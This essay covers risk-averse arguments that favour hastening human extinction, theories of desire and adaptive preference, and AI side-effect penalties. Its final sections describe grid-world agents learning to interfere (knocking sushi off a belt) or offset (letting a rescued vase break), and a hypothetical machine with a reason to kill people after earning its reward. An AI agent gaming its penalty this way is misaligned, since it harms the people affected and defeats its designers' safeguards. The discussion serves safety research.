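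Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, a reply to Pettigrew in the journal *The Monist*, give a simple example. A civilization has a 0.7 chance of becoming a utopia, worth 100, and a 0.3 chance of becoming a dystopia, worth −100. If it dies out, the result is worth 0. Its expected utility if it continues is

0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × (−100) = 40,

so someone who maximizes expected utility wants it to continue. But if r(p) = p², then r(0.7) = 0.49, and continuing is worth

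(1 − 0.49) × (−100) + 0.49 × 100 = −2.

This is below 0, so the risk-averse agent prefers extinction. Moving the zero would not change her choice, but changing how extinction compares with utopia and dystopia could. She prefers extinction as long as she values it above −2, but if she valued it at −10, she would want the civilization to continue.

Pettigrew's own model has four possible futures. He measures value as total human pleasure minus pain, with one unit for each year of life at an extraordinarily high level of pleasure. Ten billion people living this way for a billion years would be worth 10¹⁹ units. The last column shows the weight each future gets if r(p) = p¹·⁵.

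| Future | Utility | Probability | Risk-averse weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | about 3 in 100 million |
| Long and mediocre, or shorter and happy | 10¹¹ | about 0.99 | about 0.985 |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 0.01 | about 0.015 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | about 15 in 100 million |

The long happy future is a hundred times as likely as the long miserable one, but the risk function gives the miserable one nearly five times as much weight.

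A donor can give money either to a charity that lowers the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000 or to one that peacefully raises it by the same amount. The probabilities of the other futures change in proportion. Lowering the probability of extinction adds about a billion units of expected utility. But for a risk-averse donor, the harm of making the miserable future more likely outweighs the good of making the happy one more likely, so she should give to the charity that raises the probability of extinction. Her aversion to risk is not unusual. With the same risk function, a birdwatcher would rather be sure of seeing 36 new species than have an even chance of seeing 100 or none.

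Pettigrew does not urge anyone to make such a donation. He says many people will take the result as a refutation of the longtermist's ethics, and he is undecided about what to conclude from it.

He shows that the result holds when the probability of extinction changes, but some other changes reverse it. If art and science made the long happy future more than about 2.5 times as valuable, the donor in this example should try to prevent extinction. The same is true if the miserable future had a probability of 1 in 25 million instead of 1 in 10 million, with the same risk function. Nobody can estimate such a probability to within a factor of three, so the model gives little practical guidance even to people who accept its other assumptions.

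### Whose attitude to risk should count

So far, the argument gives only risk-averse donors a reason to hasten extinction. Pettigrew extends it to everyone by considering the attitudes to risk of the people a choice affects. In his example, eight hikers are roped together on a dangerous mountain, and the leader must decide, without consulting the others, whether to go on. They all agree on the dangers and the value of reaching the top, but three are too risk-averse to want to continue. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back. He concludes that when a choice could harm other people, we should combine their attitudes to risk and give extra weight to those of the more cautious. Since most people are fairly risk-averse, and future people probably will be too, even a donor who doesn't mind risk may have to choose as if she did.

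Kowalczyk and Venkatesh doubt that other people's attitudes to risk should count in this way. If such an attitude is only someone's own view about how to pursue his goals, it is unclear why anyone else should adopt it when acting in his interests. But if it reflects what is good for him, there is a different problem. Suppose Ann and Bob have the preferences Allais described, and we have to choose between two policies.

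| | 1% chance | 1% chance | 98% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A: Ann | small benefit | small benefit | small benefit |
| Policy A: Bob | large benefit | nothing | nothing |
| Policy B: Ann | large benefit | nothing | small benefit |
| Policy B: Bob | small benefit | small benefit | nothing |

Ann prefers policy A because it gives her a small benefit for certain. Bob prefers it because, with so little chance of winning anything, he would rather try for the large benefit. If their preferences reflect what is good for them, A is better for both. But in every column, the two policies give out the same pair of benefits, sometimes to different people. Someone who is impartial between Ann and Bob should therefore be indifferent between the policies.

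They also give another reason why the leader should turn back, which is that she should not expose people to a serious risk of harm without their consent. This explains why a surgeon may perform a risky operation on a patient who has agreed to it, even if she doesn't know how he feels about risk in general, and why we may give a friend a raffle ticket instead of its value in cash. Pettigrew had already limited his principle to choices that might cause harm. He says we may book a holiday in Bucharest, which might be good or wonderful, for a cautious companion who would prefer the reliable pleasures of Budapest. But with this limit, the duty not to harm people without their consent seems to explain most of what the principle was meant to explain.

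Future people create a further difficulty because our choices affect who will exist, which philosophers call the non-identity problem. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine a woman who can have a child in her turbulent twenties or a different child in her settled thirties. The earlier child would have an even chance of a very happy or very unhappy life, and would grow up risk-averse. The later child would certainly have a satisfactory life, but would grow up to love risk. The earlier child would favour the safe option of waiting, and the later child would favour the gamble of not waiting, so whichever choice she makes, she should have made the other.

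We could instead judge each option by the attitudes of the people who would exist if we chose it. But this rule could favour the city over the suburbs even if life is equally uncertain in both places and slightly nicer in the suburbs. If children raised in the city come to love risk and children raised in the suburbs come to fear it, a child in the city would think more highly of the same gamble.

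Pettigrew anticipated that changing populations would cause problems. He answers that if we would reject a risk on behalf of each possible population taken alone, we should also reject it when we don't know which of them will exist. This is plausible, but it helps only if every possible population is cautious enough, which Kowalczyk and Venkatesh think unlikely. Mogensen (2024) also denies that respect for other people's attitudes requires us to avoid risk on behalf of future generations, partly because it is difficult to weigh people's claims when the population can vary. These objections are serious for the version of the argument meant to cover everyone, but they don't affect a donor who is risk-averse and decides by her own attitude to risk.

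### Making the future safer instead

That donor has another way to avoid a miserable future, which is to work against whatever would make it miserable. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh mention permanent totalitarianism, war, poverty and factory farming. If she can reduce the probability of misery by some fixed amount, it is better to make a good future more likely than to make extinction more likely, whatever her attitude to risk. In the example with r(p) = p², moving a single percentage point from dystopia to utopia gives r(0.71) = 0.5041, and continuing is then worth

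0.4959 × (−100) + 0.5041 × 100 = 0.82.

This is already better than extinction.

Pettigrew considers a similar reply. If a charity that prevents extinction can spend some of its money on improving the future, he says, so can a charity that hastens extinction. He tests what happens when both make the better futures more likely, given that humanity survives. The donor with r(p) = p¹·⁵ soon switches to preventing extinction, but a donor with r(p) = p² still favours hastening it even after very large improvements. So preventing extinction might still be the worse choice for some donors, but this does not answer the objection, because someone could also spend all her money on improving the future without trying to change the probability of extinction.

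Attempts to hasten extinction might also increase suffering. Pettigrew assumes a peaceful and painless end, but people are unlikely to stop having children voluntarily, and that plan would fail unless everyone did. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh point out that the realistic alternatives, such as climate catastrophe, war or dangerous artificial intelligence, could leave survivors in the kind of world the donor fears.

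They end with a puzzle about risk aversion itself. Suppose there is a second inhabited planet. The same facts will turn both civilizations into utopias or both into dystopias, with the same odds as before. Humanity can end itself now, or it can wait for a technology that has a 50% chance of letting it end both civilizations. A risk-averse agent who thinks neither civilization is worth the gamble might be expected to wait. But with r(p) = p², ending only our own now is worth −2, and waiting is worth

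(1 − 0.7225) × (−100) + (0.7225 − 0.1225) × 0 + 0.1225 × 100 = −15.5.

Waiting halves the probabilities of both a dystopia on the other planet, from 0.3 to 0.15, and a utopia, from 0.7 to 0.35. The squared weights shrink faster for the good outcome. So although Pettigrew's donor considers the other civilization an unacceptable gamble, she would rather leave it alone than wait for a chance to prevent it. Bernard Williams suggested that anyone who truly took on all the suffering in the world would annihilate the planet, and other planets like it. The donor has a different motive, which can lead her to give up the chance of preventing suffering elsewhere.

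### Repeated gambles

People who don't want the world to end might still end it by taking a series of risks that each seem worth taking. Suppose that humanity could last another 10,000 centuries, each worth 1 unit. In any century, people can double the value of that century by accepting a 1 in 1,000 chance that the world will end when that century does. If they care only about their own century, they will always accept. Humanity would then last about 1,000 centuries on average, for an expected total of about 2,000 units instead of 10,000.

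This result comes from ignoring most of the value at risk, so it does not show that extinction is rational for people who care about the future. Someone who counted all the later centuries would refuse the gamble at the start, because it would add 1 unit but lose 0.001 × 9,999, or about 10 units, in expectation.

The argument is stronger if the benefits last. Suppose that each gamble makes the entire remaining future 1% more valuable, again with a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending the world, an outcome we can value at zero. Accepting a gamble multiplies expected utility by 0.999 × 1.01 ≈ 1.009, so an agent who maximizes expected utility should accept each one, no matter how many she has already accepted. After 10,000 gambles, the probability that the world still exists is about 1 in 22,000. She has made its end almost certain without ever preferring it, since she would have preferred the same benefits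 without the risk. This argument assumes that the future can always become 1% better. If there is a limit to how good it can be, the improvements will eventually become too small to justify the risk, and she should stop.

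## Whether desires should change once an outcome is settled

A person might take many small gambles that together make the end of the world almost certain, without ever wanting the world to end. Once its end is settled, can she still want it not to end, and should she? Some philosophers hold that people cannot go on desiring something once they believe it is already true. The Stoics held that a wise person who knew what was fated would come to want it.

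### The death of desire

In Plato's *Symposium*, Socrates persuades the poet Agathon that people long only for what they lack. Healthy people seem to be an exception, because they want to be healthy. Socrates answers that they want to stay healthy in the future, and they don't have that yet. In *The Logic of the Liver*, Lauria finds similar ideas in Aquinas, Descartes, Locke and Hobbes. Hobbes thought that "desire" and "love" name the same attitude, except that we say "desire" when its object is absent and usually "love" when it is present. He distinguished "aversion" from "hate" in the same way.

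Philosophers now call this the "death of desire" principle. Lauria (2017), in *The ‘Guise of the Ought-to-Be’*, illustrates it with Sam, who has always wanted to see Niagara Falls. Mary takes him there, and she is puzzled when he tells her, while looking at the falls, that he wants to see them. Sam might want to keep seeing the falls, but that is a different desire.

Lauria's thesis holds roughly that if a person believes at time t that p is or was the case, she does not desire p at t. The principle refers to belief rather than fact because Sam can still want to see Niagara Falls while looking at them, if he thinks they are Victoria Falls. It covers only beliefs about the present and past because Sam can want to visit Los Angeles while being sure that he will.

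This principle is narrower than Jeffrey's zero result, which covers whatever an agent is certain of, including the future. It also allows the comet agent's attitude to the impact, because she wants the impact not to happen and doesn't believe that this is the case. The principle would remove a desire only from someone who wanted the impact, and only after it had happened. Lauria makes a similar point about the past. Someone who believes that she has been to Los Angeles cannot wish that she had been there, but she can wish that she had not.

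Lauria uses the principle to argue against two popular theories of desire. On the first, to desire something is to evaluate it positively. But people can go on evaluating something positively once they have it, and being happy that Mary is on your side even requires believing that she is. On the second, to desire something is to be disposed to bring it about. This seems to explain why desires end, since people don't try to bring about what they think is already the case. Lauria replies with the example of Othello, who has just drunk a gin and tonic and believes he can travel back in time. He may still be disposed to go back and have that very drink, but he no longer wants it. The example is hard to judge because it isn't clear what someone with such a strange belief would want.

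In Lauria's own theory, to desire something is to represent it as what ought to be. Once Sam has answered a question, it is no longer true that he ought to answer it, and his desire to answer it likewise ends. Another of Lauria's examples is that cancer ought not to exist. Because cancer does exist, this requirement is unmet and has not lapsed. Similarly, if this theory is right, the impact would leave the comet agent's desire unmet, so the desire would have no reason to end.

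### Gladness and sorrow

Lauria and Deonna (2017), in their *Introduction* to a collection of essays on desire, describe the principle as a dogma that philosophers have often taken for granted. Aversions seem to be an exception. Atheist Ethicist's blog post *On Desire 2018 Part 11 Death of Death* (2018) points out that a person's desire not to be in pain does not vanish whenever she isn't in pain. If it did, she would have no motive to stay free of pain.

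Socrates could reply that she is motivated by a desire for something she doesn't yet have, freedom from pain in the future. But this makes her attitude sound more complicated than it is. She has one lasting dislike of pain, and it seems odd to say that part of it disappears each time a headache ends. Lauria allows that the principle may not hold for general desires without a date, such as the desire to treat people with respect. Someone can keep that desire while believing that she already satisfies it. The desire not to be in pain is plausibly of this kind.

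In a chapter of Lauria and Deonna's *The Nature of Desire* (2017), Graham Oddie proposes a way to keep what is right on both sides. He imagines Hillary Clinton narrowly winning the 2016 election. She would stop campaigning and no longer want to *become* the first female president, because nobody can become that twice. But she could naturally say that she now *was* what she most wanted to be.

Oddie explains this by separating a basic desire, which is a preference for one thing over its absence, from the attitudes it forms when combined with different beliefs. In his example, Héloise strongly prefers that God exist. At first she doesn't know whether God exists, and she hopes. When an argument convinces her that God exists, she is deeply satisfied, and when a later one convinces her of the opposite, she is frustrated. Her preference stays the same throughout. The comet agent could go through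 the same changes.

| What she believes | What she prefers | Her attitude |
|---|---|---|
| The comet may or may not hit | survival | hope |
| The comet will miss | survival | gladness |
| The comet will hit | survival | sorrow |

On this account, the hopeful, forward-looking kind of desire that moves people to act ends when the uncertainty does. Gladness or sorrow replaces it, and both depend on the preference that was there before. Oddie remarks that a person who stopped preferring something as soon as he was sure of it would probably be disappointed, not satisfied. Similarly, if the comet agent stopped preferring survival on the day the astronomers announced the impact, she would have nothing to be sorry about.

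The dispute is then largely about which attitudes count as desires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), philosophers who define desire by its link to action can say that a desire no action could satisfy, such as the desire never to have been born, is only a wish. On that view, the comet agent's desire becomes a wish when the last rocket fails, but she still ranks survival above extinction.

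*Revisiting Aquinas on the Passion of Despair* gives the example of a climber who wants to reach a summit by midday and sprains an ankle. On Aquinas's account, the climber despairs, and despair dulls both the desire and the activity that desire would have led to. It makes sense to stop climbing, since the climber can no longer reach the top by midday, but the climber can stop without deciding that the summit was not worth reaching.

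### Chrysippus and the muddy foot

A person can still prefer that a settled outcome had not come about, but Chrysippus thought that a wise person who knew the outcome would not. Epictetus, who taught Stoic philosophy around the year 100, reports this view in the *Discourses* (Book II, chapter 6). Chrysippus says that as long as he does not know what is coming, he will choose whatever is more likely to bring him natural advantages such as health, because God made him to choose them. But if he knew that he was fated to be ill now, he would have an impulse towards illness. He compares himself to a foot, which would have an impulse to get muddy if it had a mind.

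For the Stoics, an impulse was more than a willingness to put up with something. It was the movement of the mind that leads to action. The foot is meant to explain how anyone could have such an impulse towards illness. Taken by itself, a foot might as well stay clean. But it belongs to someone who has to cross a muddy road, and as part of a body it should want to step in the mud. We can reconstruct the argument like this:

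1. A wise and good god arranges everything that is fated.
2. So whatever is fated is best for the world as a whole.
3. People are parts of the world, as feet are parts of bodies, and a rational part wants what is best for the whole.
4. Chrysippus knows that he is fated to be ill.
5. So if he is rational, he wants to be ill.

The Stoics also thought that only virtue is good. They considered health worth choosing but not necessary for living well, so Chrysippus would give up less by welcoming illness than most patients would. He seldom knows what is fated, so the argument for welcoming illness rarely applies. Until he knows, he should look after his health, which includes calling the doctor, as his answer to the Lazy Argument implies.

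Even if we accept every premise, the argument does not show that we have a reason to want an outcome because it is settled. It uses fate only as evidence of what is good. Chrysippus wants what is best for the whole from the start, and he changes his mind about the illness because he learns that it is part of the best plan. In the same way, someone who wants to take the quickest train may change her mind about the 9:15 after reading the timetable, though she still wants the quickest train. If a god had told Chrysippus that his illness would be best for the world, but had left it to him whether to fall ill, he should have wanted it just as much.

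Without a good god, the fact that an outcome is settled is not even evidence that it is for the best. We can tell from the comet's orbit where it is going, but not whether the impact is for the best. Someone who gives up the first premise therefore also loses the second, and has no reason left to think she should want the impact.

Hippolytus, a Christian writer of the third century, reports that the Stoics compared people to a dog tied to a cart. The dog can trot along willingly or be dragged, but it will go the same way in either case. This is good advice against struggling, even if nobody is driving the cart, because being dragged hurts. But it is only a reason to keep up, which the dog can do while still wishing the cart were going somewhere else.

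### Sour grapes

A person might want to change her preferences because it is painful to want what she cannot have. The usual warning against this is La Fontaine's fable of the fox who could not reach some grapes and decided that they were sour. Lauria thinks the fox is wrong to stop wanting the grapes just because he can't get them. If Sam believes that it is sunny in London when it is raining, he should change his belief, but if he wants it to be sunny, the rain is not a sufficient reason to want something else.

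This shows that frustration alone is not a good enough reason to drop a desire, but it leaves open whether there could be other reasons, such as the distress the desire causes. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) distinguishes *adaptive preferences* from *character planning*. The fox in the fable has an adaptive preference, which changes to match his options without his choosing or noticing the change. In character planning, a person deliberately tries to shape her own desires, as Stoics and Buddhists have recommended.

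Elster thought the results tend to differ too. People with adaptive preferences usually devalue what they can't have, while those who plan their characters usually learn to value what they can have. With the grapes, these changes are equivalent because the zero of a utility scale is arbitrary, so lowering the value of the grapes by 10 is the same as raising the value of everything else by 10. The changes differ for the comet agent because it cares about two things.

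| | Survival rather than extinction | Good years rather than bad |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 80 | 20 |
| After sour grapes | 10 | 20 |
| After character planning | 80 | 40 |

Suppose someone cannot prevent the end of the world. Through character planning, she comes to get more out of her remaining years while still thinking the end of the world is as bad as she did before. If she responds with sour grapes instead, the end of the world hardly matters to her, but her remaining years are worth no more to her than they were.

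Elster suggests testing whether a preference is adaptive by asking whether the old preference would return if the option became available again. Suppose a violinist injures her hand, takes up teaching, and says she now prefers it to performing. Then a surgeon offers to repair the hand. If she immediately wants to go back on stage, her preference for teaching probably depended on having no alternative. If she would rather stay with her pupils, even though she remembers well what performing was like, she has probably learned something about teaching.

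The test can let the worst cases pass, though. A fox who has thoroughly convinced himself that the grapes are sour won't want them even when he can reach them. His old preference fails to return because he has deceived himself so well, not because he has learned anything about grapes.

Donald Bruckner's *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) argues that many adaptive preferences are rational and worth pursuing. He judges a preference by whether the person endorses it on reflection, not by whether it arose in response to her options. This is plausible, because most of our preferences arose partly in response to our options. Someone who grew up by the sea may love sailing because she had a boat and no mountains nearby, but that doesn't make her love of sailing suspect. The violinist could also know why she started teaching and be glad that she did.

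A difficulty for this defence is that a person's reflections may have adapted along with her preferences. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum have worried about people who live with poverty or oppression for so long that they learn to want very little. A woman who was never allowed to go to school may sincerely endorse her lack of interest in it, but we shouldn't take her contentment as a reason to keep her out.

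This worry depends largely on somebody being able to open the school. Her contentment is convenient for the people who keep it closed and makes them less likely to change their minds. Nobody is keeping the comet on its course, so the comet agent's acceptance would not excuse anyone. Lauria's complaint about the fox would still apply to her adaptation, but it would not help maintain an injustice.

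### People who come to like what they expect

Experiments suggest that many people adapt as the fox does, and that they start before the outcome is settled. Aaron Kay, Maria Jimenez and John Jost tested this shortly before the US presidential election of 2000, in a study of "sour grapes" and "sweet lemons" published in 2002. They gave Democrats, Republicans and people who supported neither party different forecasts, ranging from a clear victory for George W. Bush to a clear victory for Al Gore. The participants then rated how desirable each man's presidency would be.

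People who supported a party found a presidency more desirable the more likely it was, whether or not the candidate was their own, but people who supported neither party did not show this pattern. If people had inferred that the likely winner was the better candidate, we might expect those with no party to do so at least as readily. The effect also appeared in a second experiment, about changes in students' tuition fees, when the change was large enough for the students to care about.

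The shifting zero of Jeffrey's scale could explain at most part of these results. Bad news scores higher on that scale as it becomes more likely, which could explain why a Democrat rated a Bush presidency as more desirable when it seemed more likely. But good news scores lower as it becomes more likely, and participants rated their own candidate higher when that candidate seemed more likely to win. Their preferences, or at least what they said about them, seem to have changed.

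Certainty itself appears to affect how people feel about an outcome. Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012) told some participants that a lower speed limit would definitely come into force, and others that there was still a small chance it would not. Compared with people who heard nothing about whether it would be adopted, the first group liked the lower limit more and the second group liked it less. So people may resent a restriction while they can still hope to escape it, then start to find merits in it once they think they can't.

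In three field studies published in 2018, Laurin surveyed people in the days just before and just after an expected change took effect: a ban on plastic water bottles in San Francisco, new restrictions on smoking in Ontario, and the inauguration of Donald Trump. In each case, people viewed the new situation more favourably, or played down their losses more, just after the change than just before it. They had known for some time that the change was coming, so news of it can't easily explain the difference. Laurin had registered her plan for one of the studies in advance, which makes it less likely that she found the pattern only by looking for it in many places.

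This affects how much people should trust their own acceptance of an outcome, though it doesn't settle what they ought to prefer. Suppose the comet agent notices, as the date approaches, that the end of the world no longer seems so bad. If people tend to come round to whatever they think is inevitable, she would probably feel this way whether or not it was bad. Her feeling is therefore weak evidence that the end of the world isn't bad, though she might take it as a sign that she is seeing things more clearly.

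### The safe agent

We can turn the fox's habit into a formal rule and see where it leads. Suppose that each of an agent's possible moves leads to exactly one outcome, and let n(o) be the number of moves that lead to outcome o. A *safe agent* prefers one outcome to another whenever more of her moves lead to it:

o₁ is better than o₂ if n(o₁) > n(o₂).

She is safe from disappointment. If nine of her ten moves lead to the impact and one launches a working rocket, she prefers the impact. Even if she chooses a move at random, she has a 90% chance of getting what she wants. The comet agent would have a 10% chance of doing so.

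But people don't usually choose at random. If the comet agent knows what each move does, she will launch the rocket and get what she wants every time. The safe agent will make one of her other nine moves and be just as satisfied when the comet hits. The rule gives an agent an advantage only if she has little control over what she does, and it makes her waste whatever control she has.

Her preferences also depend on how we count her moves. If we count launching on each of twenty mornings as a separate move, then twenty moves lead to survival and nine lead to the impact, so she now prefers survival, even though only the description has changed. We could avoid this by having her prefer whatever is most probable, but then she would want every disaster she expected.

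When all her moves lead to the impact, the safe agent is just as satisfied as someone in a perfect world. A jailer could satisfy her completely by locking every door except the one to her cell. This is a good reason not to measure how well a person's life is going by how well her preferences match her options. The safe agent also differs from Chrysippus, who would welcome his illness because he thought it was for the best. She would welcome any outcome simply because she could not avoid it.

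### Giving up at 95 per cent

The safe agent makes an extreme version of a mistake that an ordinary person could make by accepting a harm too soon. Suppose that the comet agent is 95% sure that the impact is inevitable. In the remaining 5% of cases, a rocket would deflect the comet, but building it would take up her good years. If nobody builds it, the comet will hit. On the original scale, her options are worth

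build the rocket: 0.05 × 80 + 0.95 × 0 = 4

spend the years well: 20.

On this evidence, she should spend the years well. Someone who had stopped caring about the world would do the same, so up to this point her preference for survival makes no difference to what she does.

Now suppose that an astronomer could find out for certain whether a rocket would work. If it would, she would build it and end up with 80. If not, she would have her good years, worth 20. Her prospects with the astronomer's help are therefore

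0.05 × 80 + 0.95 × 20 = 23,

and the information is worth 3 units. If each good year adds 2 units, she should be willing to give up as much as a year and a half of good living for it.

This value depends on her still caring about survival. Let g be the gap between her utilities for survival and extinction. For the gaps below, the information is worth 0.05 × (g − 20) if g is more than 20, and nothing otherwise.

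| Gap between survival and extinction | Value of the information | What she does if a rocket would work |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 3 | builds it |
| 50 | 1.5 | builds it |
| 20 | 0 | does not mind either way |
| 0 | 0 | spends the years well |

If the gap shrinks to 20 or below, she has no reason to ask the astronomer. She may still have a modest preference for survival, but it no longer justifies giving up her good years. Because she doesn't ask, she never finds out whether she was in the 5%, and her belief stays at 95%. If a hundred agents each accepted such a comet at this point, about five would let the world end when they could have saved it.

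By her original preferences, adapting early leaves her 3 units worse off if the astronomer is available. The loss grows with the stakes. If survival were 8,000 units better than extinction, building the rocket would be worth 0.05 × 8,000 = 400 units even without the astronomer, so giving up would leave her 380 units worse off. The speed-limit experiment suggests how this could happen in practice. If people accept what they think is certain but resist what is only likely, then anyone who wants them to stop resisting has a motive to tell them that a likely outcome is certain.

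Acceptance also has benefits that could outweigh a loss of 3 units. If dread would spoil more than a year and a half of the time she has left, she might reasonably prefer to be rid of it now. But she could ask the astronomer first and try to accept the answer afterwards, which would give her most of the relief without the loss. She may also be able to reduce the dread without changing the preference, as the dog can trot along without approving of the cart's direction. For example, many people would prefer a distant war to end and still sleep well.

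How much the comet agent loses by accepting the outcome early also depends on whether her old preference would come back. Elster treats a preference that returns as soon as the option reopens as a sign of adaptation. A fox who calls the grapes sour until he sees a ladder loses only what he could have gained by looking for ladders himself, because he will still climb one that somebody brings him, even if his change of mind seems a little shameful. The same would be true of the comet agent if her concern for the world returned when she heard that a rocket could work. If she had adapted so thoroughly that it did not return, she would not build the rocket even if the astronomer gave her the news for free.

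## How to score only the harm an agent adds

People can do little about which harms they mind, but the designer of an artificial agent has to choose, because the agent will act on whatever preferences she gives it. Suppose she wants a robot to carry a box across a room without breaking a vase. Penalizing the robot for every harm, whoever causes it, would give it a reason to leave its work and stop other people from breaking things. She can avoid this by penalizing only the harm the robot adds, but then she needs a rule for which harms would have occurred anyway.

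Harms that are the same whatever the robot does don't affect how its actions compare, just as the comet agent could ignore the impact when choosing how to spend her years. The difficult harms are those the robot could prevent but should not, and those it could cause even though the rule treats them as unavoidable.

### Three baselines

The usual approach is to compare what happens with a *baseline*, a course of events that stands for the world without the agent's influence. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent a score at each step of

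r − β × d,

where r is the reward for its task, d measures how far the world has moved from the baseline, and β sets how much such changes matter. This is a penalty and not a ban, because some tasks require irreversible changes. A robot can't make an omelette without breaking eggs, so the reward for the omelette should outweigh the penalty. The small gain from taking a shorter path should not outweigh the penalty for breaking a vase.

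They compare three baselines:

- the *starting state*, which is the world as it was when the agent began;
- *inaction*, which is the world as it would be now if the agent had never done anything;
- *stepwise inaction*, which is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing in place of its latest action.

Krakovna and colleagues tested these baselines in small grid worlds, where a simple agent learned by trial and error. Two of the worlds contained a conveyor belt.

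### The sushi and the vase

One belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person, who will eat it. The agent has to reach a certain square, which takes equally long whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt, so it should leave the dish alone. But if the baseline is the starting state, the agent gets a penalty when the person eats the sushi, because that can't be undone. It can avoid the penalty by knocking the dish off, and it learned to do so with two of the three ways of measuring d. Krakovna and colleagues call this *interference*.

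The crudest measure records only how easily the agent could return to the baseline, in this case the starting state. Under this measure, the agent did not interfere. It could never return to the starting state, so it incurred the maximum penalty whatever it did, and the penalty did not affect its choice. This is a poor solution, because the measure would also penalize breaking one vase as much as breaking a hundred.

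Both inaction baselines prevent interference. The person would have eaten the sushi if the agent had done nothing, so the meal does not depart from the baseline.

The other belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end. The agent gets a reward of 50 for taking the vase off, and the episode lasts 20 steps. The agent should move the vase to safety and then stop. But under the inaction baseline the vase breaks, so an intact vase counts as a departure from the baseline. Suppose the agent loses 1 point for every step on which the world differs from the baseline. If it rescues the vase at once and leaves it safe, it scores 50 − 20 = 30. If it puts the vase back and the world matches the baseline again after five steps, it scores 50 − 5 = 45. The agent therefore does better by collecting the reward and then letting the vase break, which Krakovna and colleagues call *offsetting*.

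Offsetting would be much worse in a machine built to deflect a comet. The baseline is what would have happened if the machine had never acted, and in that case the comet would have killed everyone. People's survival would therefore count as a departure from the baseline, so once the machine had its reward for deflecting the comet, it would have a reason to kill them.

The stepwise baseline removes this incentive. Once the vase is off the belt, the agent compares its next action with doing nothing from that point on, which would leave the vase safe. Putting it back would incur a new penalty.

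This baseline needs a correction for delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later. By the time it breaks, it would break even if the agent did nothing, so the agent is never penalized. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare two forecasts, one in which the agent takes the action and then does nothing, and one in which it does nothing instead. The vase breaks only in the first forecast, so the agent is penalized when it puts the vase on the belt.

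If the penalty covers both gains and losses in what the agent could still bring about, the three baselines lead to the following behaviour.

| Baseline | Sushi | Vase |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | takes it from the person | rescues it |
| Inaction | leaves it alone | rescues it, then puts it back |
| Stepwise inaction | leaves it alone | rescues it |

Whether the agent has anything to offset also depends on how the engineer measures d. If only losses count, and the agent doesn't mind how long it would take to reverse a change, it incurs no penalty for rescuing the vase, because it could always put it back. So it has nothing to offset, even under the inaction baseline.

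These experiments are good evidence about the incentives that each baseline creates. They are weaker evidence that the method would work outside a grid, because the agent used a perfect simulator to predict what would happen if it did nothing. Krakovna and colleagues also chose the value of β that worked best for each penalty in each world.

### When doing nothing is dangerous

Doing nothing isn't always harmless. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car along a winding road. If it did nothing at any point, the car would crash and spill any coffee inside, so the stepwise baseline doesn't penalize the agent for spilling the coffee as it drives. The same problem arises with a robot surgeon halfway through an operation. If it stopped, the patient would die, so almost any careless way of finishing would be better than the baseline.

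The spilled coffee counts as unavoidable only because we compared the driver with one who lets go of the wheel. It would be better to compare the driver with one who keeps following the road, but that baseline doesn't apply to a surgeon. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to define a safe default that works for every task. The engineer has to decide what people are entitled to expect from the agent, which is partly a moral question.

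### Counterfactual harm

Distance from a baseline is only a rough guide to harm, since many changes hurt nobody. Jonathan Richens, Rory Beard and Daniel Thompson measure harm more directly in *Counterfactual harm* (2022). On the account they build on, an act harms a person if she would have been better off without it. In its simplest form, the amount of harm is

h = max(0, utility under the default act − utility under the actual act),

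where both utilities are for the same person in the same circumstances. The harm can't fall below zero, so benefits to one person do not cancel harm to another.

Suppose that 60 of every 100 patients with a disease would survive without treatment. Drug A cures half of the patients who would otherwise die and does nothing for the rest. Drug B cures everyone but causes a fatal allergic reaction in a fifth of patients, whether or not the disease would have killed them.

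| Per 100 patients | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Would have lived, and live | 60 | 48 |
| Would have lived, but die | 0 | 12 |
| Would have died, but live | 20 | 32 |
| Would have died, and die | 20 | 8 |
| Total survivors | 80 | 80 |

If survival has a utility of 1 and death has a utility of 0, both drugs have an expected utility of 0.8. Compared with the default of no treatment, drug A harms nobody, while drug B has an expected harm of 0.12 because, out of every 100 patients, it kills 12 who would have lived untreated.

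An agent that maximizes expected utility is indifferent between the drugs, because it will accept more harm in return for an equal increase in benefit. An agent that dislikes risk, in the sense of penalizing the variance of the outcome, is indifferent too, because the variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for both drugs. This agent considers how often patients die but not whether they would have died anyway. The harm-averse agent in *Counterfactual harm* instead maximizes

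expected utility − λ × expected harm,

where λ says how averse to harm it is. Drug A still scores 0.8, but drug B scores 0.8 − 0.12λ, so the agent chooses drug A whenever λ is above zero. It will still accept some harm for a large enough benefit. If only 15% of patients reacted badly to drug B, 85 would survive and 9 would die who would otherwise have lived. The agent would then choose drug B if

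0.85 − 0.09λ > 0.8,

that is, if λ were less than about 0.56.

The choice of default matters here as much as the choice of baseline did for the vase. Suppose drug B is already the standard treatment, so the engineer makes it the default. Drug B then does no harm, by definition. If patients react to drug B equally often whether or not drug A would have cured them, 16 of the 20 patients who die on drug A would have lived on drug B, so drug A is now the harmful one.

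The harm a treatment does is also hard to measure, because nobody can observe the same patient with and without it. Suppose a clinical trial shows that 60% of patients survive without treatment and 80% survive on each drug. For every 100 patients treated, either drug could have killed anywhere from 0 to 20 who would otherwise have lived. Both we and the harm-averse agent need to know how the drugs work to narrow that range.

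*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines the harm an AI system expects to do by comparing the system's decision with a default one. It proves that the system's external behaviour limits how large this expected harm could be, so an observer can roughly estimate it.

### Harm that would have happened anyway

Drug B also kills 8 patients whom the disease would have killed, so by the counterfactual measure it doesn't harm them. That may be acceptable for patients who were certain to die anyway. But suppose that two people, unaware of each other, each put a fatal dose of poison in a man's tea. Either dose alone would have killed him, so by this measure neither person harmed him. Similarly, two machines that each did enough damage to destroy a house would both escape the penalty.

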